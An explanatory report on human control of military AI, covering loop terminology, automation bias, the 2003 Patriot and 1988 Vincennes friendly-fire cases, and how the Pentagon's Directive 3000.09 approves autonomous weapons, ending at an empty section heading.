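# Human control of military AI and the choice of what to invest in

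## What human control means, and two reasons to buy military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when vehicles will break down, to route supplies, to sort intelligence and, in some weapons, to recognize a target. The hardest choices concern software that plays a part in the decision to use force. A government has to settle which parts of that decision a machine may carry out, and which machines are worth buying. Writers on the subject usually describe the decision as a "loop", a repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and ask where the human stands in relation to it.

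Three terms describe how much control a person has over a military AI system. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can step in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories of weapon: semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous.

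### One strike under three arrangements

Suppose a drone's camera picks up what may be a mobile missile launcher on a country road. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the work that follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps make up the *targeting cycle*, though broader versions start earlier, with a commander's objectives.

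Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Fixing means identifying it and locating it precisely enough to hit. Tracking means keeping sensors on it, and if they lose it the staff may have to start again. The "target" step can take longest because staff check the launcher against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire), estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The force then confirms one last time that the target is hostile, fires, and finds out what the strike did. A launcher may drive off at any moment, so the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes.

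| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software flags a shape on the road; an analyst decides whether to look closer | Software flags the shape and turns more sensors on it; an operator watches | A commander has set the area, the hours and the type of target before launch; the weapon searches alone |
| Fix | The analyst compares images and confirms a launcher | Software classifies the shape as a launcher; the operator can reject the label | The weapon compares its sensor readings with a stored target profile |
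| Track | The operator keeps the sensors on it | Software holds the track; the operator looks out for civilian traffic | The weapon holds the track |
| Target | Staff check the law and the rules for this launcher; a commander approves the strike | Staff made the checks in advance for launchers in general; software assigns a weapon | Staff made the checks in advance, and nobody can revise them |
| Engage | The operator fires | The system fires unless the operator halts it in time | The weapon strikes |
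| Assess | Analysts study the result before anyone approves another strike | Analysts study the result and can suspend the system | Analysts learn the result later, if another sensor recorded it |

In the right-hand column, a commander still chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target. But all of that judgment comes before launch and covers a class of objects, so circumstances can change afterward. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher, the commander in the first arrangement can withhold approval. In the second, the operator has to notice the bus and react before the system fires. In the third, the bus is safe only if the designers anticipated such a situation.

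Even this scheme is ambiguous, because it depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and works out the interception. A human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance to the target. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) for dropping the loop terms for these weapons altogether. He says the terms suggest a continuous supervision that ordinary guided weapons have never had.

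One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Normally a sailor controls it. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode, and the gun runs the whole engagement without operator input. Sari (2026) lists the steps as search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing and kill assessment. So a switch changes how much control the sailor has over the same gun. The lawyer Brian Cox, cited in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), describes a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers.

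The terms remain useful if they describe a specific action at a specific moment, such as choosing a target or approving a launch, rather than a machine. Official standards use other language. Many states and campaigners ask for *meaningful human control*, which means that people must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force. The United States asks for *appropriate levels of human judgment*, which does not require a person to approve each strike.

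### How a person can approve and still decide little

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A Phalanx in automatic mode is one, even if a sailor is watching it. A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal decision to a person.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Autonomous weapons operate only while forces carry out a mission, but decision support can be used at almost any stage, from drawing up target lists to judging the damage afterwards. A weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas a mistaken recommendation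 does harm only if a person acts on it.

That person can become a weaker safeguard as software proposes more targets. An officer who has an eight-hour shift to review twenty proposed targets can spend 24 minutes on each, enough to look at the imagery and telephone an analyst. If software raises the number to 480, the officer has one minute for each. The officer's formal authority is the same, but the officer sees only the candidates that the software ranked highly and often cannot work out why it did so. In the extreme case, Blanchard and Bruun write, the operator passively approves whatever comes up, and the decision-support system functions as a de facto autonomous weapon. Dorsey and Bo (2025) go further in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, arguing that such software can exclude meaningful human involvement from decisions that carry legal weight.

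This matters more than the debate over "killer robots" suggests, because armies now use such software mostly for planning and targeting, before any use of force, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. Keeping a human on the loop has a related weakness. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites decades of research in which people who moved from deciding to monitoring lost track of the situation and found it harder to intervene.

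*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It produces errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because no alarm sounded. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture was enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.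 The trials counted include those in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, the paper's adjusted estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

Both groups passed up correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who did not switch. Judging by the trial numbers, that seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

Training may well help, but sorting silhouettes for course credit is a long way from combat, and the design could not detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review's finding that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, so buying a better system can make the human check on it worse.

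### Three kinds of gap

SEBoK's *Capability (glossary)* reproduces a British defence ministry definition of a capability as "the ability to execute a specified course of action". The ministry adds that users should express a capability without reference to equipment. A *capability gap* is therefore a task that a force needs to perform but cannot, or cannot perform well, fast or often enough. For example, being unable to see over the next hill is a gap in this sense, but having no drones is not. The Pentagon plans its purchases in these terms, and one aim of the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* is to "convert capability gaps into fielded capabilities".

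*Gap-filling investment* is spending on AI to do something that one's own forces need to do but currently can't. For example, the U.S. Air Force acknowledges in its doctrine that headquarters typically have too few people for target planning. In the 2011 air campaign over Libya, according to the air commander, a support center outside the deployed headquarters developed about three quarters of the targets. Software that drafts part of this work for a short-handed staff fills a gap, and would be worth having regardless of what rivals owned.

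*Gap-creating investment* is spending on AI to gain an ability that a rival lacks and cannot soon match. For example, an air force might have its fighter pilots each direct several uncrewed aircraft when its rival has none. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued in an older assessment of US military spending on AI that machines that work as trusted partners to people could bring a significant advantage "against opponents without similar capabilities". Such an investment loses value as the rival catches up.

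A state can also create a gap in its own forces through *dependence*, the loss of a force's ability to do a task without the AI that has taken it over. Dependence grows slowly and does not appear in any budget. Planners stop building target files by hand, the schools drop the course, and the posts disappear. If an enemy then jams the network or corrupts the data, or the supplier withdraws the software, the force is worse off than before it bought the AI, because it can no longer do the task even slowly.

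One purchase can relieve a shortage, create a lead over the enemy, and make a military dependent on the software. Suppose the short-handed headquarters buys its planning software. In the first year, the backlog clears. By the third, the staff can plan a strike on a launcher before the enemy moves it, which the enemy cannot do in return. By the sixth, the planning staff has shrunk from a hundred people to twenty, none of whom has ever worked without the software. Here, taking slow human work out of the process created both the lead and the dependence. The headquarters can protect itself by keeping spare planners and drilling them in planning by hand, but it then loses part of the saving that justified the contract.

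### What a state weighs

The first argument for delegating decisions to a weapon is usually speed. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles may have no defense if a person must approve each shot. This argument is weak for strikes on fixed buildings, which the U.S. Air Force generally starts planning 72 to 96 hours ahead. The second argument is that communications can fail. A person needs a working link to approve or veto an attack, and where an enemy can jam that link, a commander must either let the weapon finish the attack alone or forgo it. The Congressional Research Service describes the ability to operate without a link as the main military attraction of autonomous weapons.

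The right degree of human control also depends on the harm each kind of error could do. A ship may be lost if its defensive gun misses a missile, but airline passengers may die if the gun fires at the wrong object. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield, with ships and aircraft at the clean end and individual people at the other. More human control does not always mean fewer mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected its output.

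Whether a decision can be reversed also matters. An officer can remove a wrong entry from a target list the next morning, but some missiles can't receive new commands after launch. Purchasing decisions also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A ministry can end a trial contract in a week, but rebuilding a planning staff takes years.

Competition with rivals is the consideration that most easily overrides the others. American officials have said that they may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do, and the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* predicts that states will take humans out of the loop if their survival depends on it. That prediction seems right, but a government that cites a rival as a reason to buy a particular system needs evidence of what the rival can actually do. Otherwise, each side will use the other's plans to justify its own.

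International humanitarian law, the law of war, sets the minimum requirements. *Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* require an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that these rules cover every use of AI in war, and it added in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that the duty to comply falls on the people using a system, never on the system itself. An attacker who deliberately shortens the time for verification must still take these precautions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

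A further rule, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, obliges the states that have joined it to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Autonomous weapons clearly fall under it. For decision-support software the position is unsettled, Blanchard and Bruun report, so the tools with the widest reach across the targeting cycle may get the least legal scrutiny. None of these rules tells a state to put the human in the loop or on it. That choice remains political, and five questions help to judge how a state has made it:

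1. What gap was at stake: a shortfall in the state's own forces, a lead over a rival, or both?
2. What did the state delegate, and at which steps?
3. What did people still check, and with how much time and information?
4. What money and institutions did it take, counting training and testing?
5. What happened?

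## Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003: automation that people could stop but did not

Missile defense is the clearest case of a decision that comes too fast for people. Suppose a short-range ballistic missile travels one kilometer per second and a radar detects it 60 kilometers away. The defenders have one minute, and their interceptor needs part of that to fly. In the time left, the crew has to notice a new *track* (the radar's running record of one moving object), work out what it is, rule out a friendly aircraft and approve a launch. A practiced crew might manage that for one missile, but if ten arrive together, it has only a few seconds for each.

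The US Army's answer was Patriot, a system of radars, control vans and missile launchers. The Army fielded it in 1984 against aircraft and later adapted it to ballistic missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud got past a Patriot battery and hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had lost precision after running too long without a restart, according to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Over the next twelve years the Pentagon made a gap-filling investment of $3 billion in Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, as Government Executive reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

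### What the computer decides and what the crew can stop

Patriot's computer identifies a hostile missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal. The battery sends a radio challenge, and friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers with a code. The computer treats an object that doesn't answer as more likely to be hostile. MIT Technology Review described how the control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The operator therefore sees the conclusion first and has to look for the evidence behind it.

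*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorizes it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. But automatic mode has few points at which an operator can influence the computer's logic without stopping the engagement altogether.

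Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces the problem to the automatic mode's origin in Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would tolerate almost any risk. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds were too fast for the semi-automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic, and the Army left the war with great confidence in it. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defense and urged the Army's developers and trainers to be cautious, without success.

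### Three incidents in two weeks

Patriot units joined the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defense at an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions.

Early on March 23, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF challenge, and the crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

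The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the British inquiry found faults on both sides. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The plane's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery. The officers who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for the Patriots' locations.

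The crew did carry out a check, but it was hardly independent of the computer. The computer had already used the missing IFF reply in labeling the target a "missile", so a crew that noticed the missing reply was only rechecking the same evidence. The crew could have gotten new evidence only from headquarters.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may count from different moments. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe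 Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004).

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was injured. According to Ding, pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. A press account in the AI Incident Database describes how Patriot operators sometimes saw incoming missiles on their screens that did not exist.

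By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

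An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. The standby arrangement gave people a veto, but that veto worked only if an officer at battalion headquarters remembered, while under attack, which mode the battalion's batteries were in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, still judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board listed three shortfalls that contributed to the friendly fire. First, the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot and the other American air-defense systems did not share a common picture of the sky, which could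 leave a battery working largely alone. Third, Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but this war brought only nine missiles in 30 days.

### How a rare error produces mostly false alarms

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged 9 missiles. If the software had recognized every missile and mislabeled one friendly flight in a thousand, it would have raised 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. About four in five of the missile symbols that crews saw would have been friendly aircraft, even though the software identified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly.

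In general, if *M* missiles and *F* friendly flights appear, and the software flags a share *d* of the missiles and a share *e* of the flights, the share of alarms that are real is *dM* / (*dM* + *eF*). With *d* at 100%, the board's counts give these results:

| Friendly flights mislabeled | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
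| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

These error rates are only illustrations, and the number of real missiles is debatable. Patriot crews chose not to fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Counting those six as true alarms raises the 18% in the second row to 27%.

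Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. That rate is low, but the two made up nearly a fifth of the eleven engagements by US units. Several batteries could also observe the same plane, which multiplied the chances of a mistake. If each of the 60 or so fire units had observed every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The true number of observations was lower, since many flights never came near a Patriot, though the board still put the possible observations in the millions.

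In the kind of war the automatic mode was meant for, with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, the same software would produce about four false alarms and 900 real ones if it misidentified one friendly flight in a thousand. The crew would then be right to trust the symbol. How far a crew should trust Patriot therefore depends on what else is flying, which a commander can estimate from the day's flight schedule before choosing a mode.

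### The USS Vincennes: right data, wrong reading

Fifteen years earlier, a crew had made the opposite mistake. On July 3, 1988, during a clash with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Ding, the official investigation found that the ship's combat system, Aegis, supplied accurate altitude data showing the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. This finding was narrower than Kahn and colleagues' account of the case. The investigators thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

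Ding puts more weight on the design of the display. The display showed a plane's altitude but not whether the plane was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on a scratch pad. An engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment. He had pushed for an indicator of the change in altitude but lost the argument.

The crew may also have been reading data about a different plane. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told, correctly, that the aircraft with that number was descending. The system did not alert the crew to the switch.

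Ding blames both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns on the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors wrote it to a fixed specification, and its users tried it only near the end of development, when changes cost too much. His case is stronger for Patriot, because tests had exposed its identification problems years before the war. For the Vincennes, nobody can know whether a better display would have changed the minds of a crew that expected an attack.

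The Patriot and Vincennes crews were in much the same position. They had four minutes at most, a display that was easy to misread or hard to question, and no quick way to find out that they were wrong. That similarity is a reason to doubt that the Patriot shootdowns show people need more control, or that the Vincennes shows they need less.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest and crudest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot's fire, withdrew the batteries' authority to shoot, even in self-defense. They now needed permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. A military that loses faith in an automatic system may have no manual method to go back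 to, because people could never do the job by hand.

To improve identification, the British inquiry's reviewer recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted the encrypted IFF mode repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for Patriot's operators. The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried out a coordination center at battalion level, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the computer's label.

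Hawley reported that simulated friendly fire was "still all-too-frequent" when the Army tested the new software and the coordination center in 2006, and that it often happened for the same reasons as in the war. The soldiers in the test had been poorly prepared, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed to this. By 2017, he thought the most important gain was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient, and the old mistakes recurred whenever a test departed from its script.

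Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had been warning the Army since 1992. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the causes. His account of the tests also makes statistical sense, because a test range with a few targets and almost no friendly planes can't reveal false alarms that occur once in thousands of flights. In 2005, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, called for simulators that present Patriot with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

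### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

On March 2, 2026, days into the war with Iran that began in February, three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the planes down by mistake. That wording suggested a missile battery, so the incident at first looked like a repeat of 2003. A day later, people familiar with the case said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a fighter with a pilot aboard, was probably responsible and that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Congressional Research Service data now list the three planes as friendly-fire losses, Valduga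 (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

A fourth American fighter, an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, and the pilot survived. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The full investigation continues.

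No public finding attributes any of these four losses to automation, but that is weak evidence either way until the full investigations are published. If pilots fired in both incidents, the Patriot case does little to explain what went wrong.

A closer parallel came in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Navy's investigation pointed to too little joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among its units, according to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026). Like most of the causes in 2003, those are failures of people and organizations. An automatic system depends on working communications and well-trained crews at least as much as a manual one.

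### How far the precedent reaches

Patriot and the Phalanx gun are the best precedents that supporters of autonomous weapons have. Both have been in service for more than 40 years, and in 2003 Patriot crews protected coalition troops from missiles that people could not have stopped unaided. Despite his criticism, Hawley does not want to ban the automatic mode. He argues that during a mass ballistic missile attack, operators who distrust the machine and intervene too much could cause the defense to fail.

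Years in service are a poor measure of safety because the automatic mode matters only when it is on and there is something to shoot at. US Patriot units engaged targets eleven times in the whole 2003 war, and two of those engagements were mistakes.

Those mistakes also happened in an unusually easy setting. A ballistic missile is fast, follows a predictable path and has nobody inside. Friendly aircraft and airliners can identify themselves by radio. A weapon that hunts for vehicles on a road has none of these advantages, because an army truck may look and move like a civilian one and neither identifies itself by radio.

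The record therefore supports automatic fire only at incoming missiles during a heavy attack, when few friendly aircraft are in the air and the crew knows when to switch the mode off. US policy similarly exempts some human-supervised defensive weapons from the senior review it requires of other autonomous weapons. But Patriot was a human-supervised defensive weapon in 2003, so that category can't replace a judgment about how crowded the sky is on a particular day.

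## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

The exemption for human-supervised defensive weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It sorts weapons by whether a person or the machine picks the target. It doesn't ban any type of weapon, but most weapons that pick their own targets need approval from three senior officials, once before development and again before troops use them.

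### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012. Its stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The text mentions no particular accident, but three of the causes of failure listed in the current version played a part in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and poor communications. The 2012 version also required that armed drones with a human in the loop be designed not to start choosing targets if they lost their radio link.

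Pentagon rules require officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years. Horowitz, who oversaw the January 2023 rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original, reviewed the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and found several changes that matter more than Horowitz's description suggests.

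Some of the changes tightened the rules. A weapon must now complete its attack within a set area as well as a set time. An approved weapon needs approval again if the military substantially changes its algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment. Program managers must also record why a weapon is exempt, so that it can't skip the review just because nobody checked whether it needed one.

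Other changes loosened the rules. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, but it is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will perform in war. The bigger change widened an exemption for defensive weapons. The old exemption covered weapons guarding a crewed base, ship or vehicle, where somebody could walk over and switch them off. The new one also covers weapons that people supervise remotely over a network. Breaking Defense noted that such a weapon may still fire unsupervised if the network fails.

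The old rule about lost radio links is gone. A human-in-the-loop weapon is now exempt from senior approval only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. The effect is much the same, because a drone designed to pick its own targets once an enemy jams it still needs approval.

### The approval process, step by step

Program managers first have to establish whether the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies. The directive excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones and anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets to a headquarters therefore seems to fall outside it, however much it influences who gets attacked. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

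If the directive does apply, the next step is to check for an exemption. Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
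- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. A weapon that selects people as targets doesn't qualify for them, though it is not banned.

The third exemption is the loosest because it has no condition about sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it came near enemy tanks, it could fight them without a senior official having approved the weapon, as long as it did not target humans, though tanks usually have people inside.

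Every other autonomous weapon goes to the senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Laboratory work and early field experiments don't need either approval.

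In the first review, the officials verify that the planned design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", accounts for risks to bystanders and keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that can't finish within those limits must break off or ask an operator for further input. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

The second review examines results. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and controls they can easily understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. Lawyers must have finished a full legal review.

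The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for keeping failures to "acceptable levels" and leaves the research under secretary to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. That is defensible, since an error rate that is tolerable for a weapon over open ocean would be too high over a town. But nobody can tell from the directive how safe an approved weapon is.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that limit, but the armed services still have a separate duty to review every weapon's legality. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules. On paper, an urgent weapon must still be tested and legally reviewed, but no senior official outside the service has to confirm that the testing or the legal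 review was good enough.

### One drone, two approvals

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone that can circle for an hour and then dive on an armored vehicle. It could buy either of two versions with the same airframe, camera and warhead.

| Stage | The operator picks the target | The drone picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The operator marks one tank on the video feed, and the drone homes in on it even if the link then fails | The commander sets an area of 25 square kilometers, a limit of 40 minutes and a model of tank; the drone searches and dives |
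| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Before development | The program records why the drone is exempt | Three officials examine the design, the test plan and a preliminary legal review |
| Testing | Realistic trials against jamming and decoys | The same, but the trials also have to cover how the drone chooses |
| Before fielding | The program records the exemption again; lawyers complete their review | Three officials examine test results, training, controls and the full legal review |
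| The Army later adds trucks to the targets | New tests where the software changes | Probably two more senior reviews, because the target set differs |
| Urgent need | There is no senior review to waive | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review |

The two columns differ in whether an operator has selected the target. An operator can select a single tank or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too broad to count as a selection, so the second drone is autonomous.

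Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in between. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one at a time, the directive does not settle whether the operator or the software selected those tanks. The swarm may need no senior review if the operator did, but it needs two if the software did. The question will come up often, because a formation under attack will nearly always scatter.

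The Army might also buy a drone that can attack with or without an operator approving each strike, and promise always to require approval. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Under the 2023 text, a drone with both modes needs the senior review even if its crews always approve each strike. But the exemption depends on whether anyone intends the drone to act autonomously, so the same software could be exempt or not depending on what intended use the program office records.

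### Why nobody has to approve each strike

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's directive that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the rewrite did not add it. The directive calls for human judgment "over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who limits a drone to 25 square kilometers, 40 minutes and one model of tank has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody sees the tank before the drone hits it.

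Requiring human approval for every strike would rule out autonomy where it is most useful, against mass missile attacks and when radio links are jammed. American officials have also argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to say what would break the rule. Three officials decide in private what is appropriate, and no published decision shows what limits they have set.

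Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, because the directive sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon.

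### How often the review has taken place

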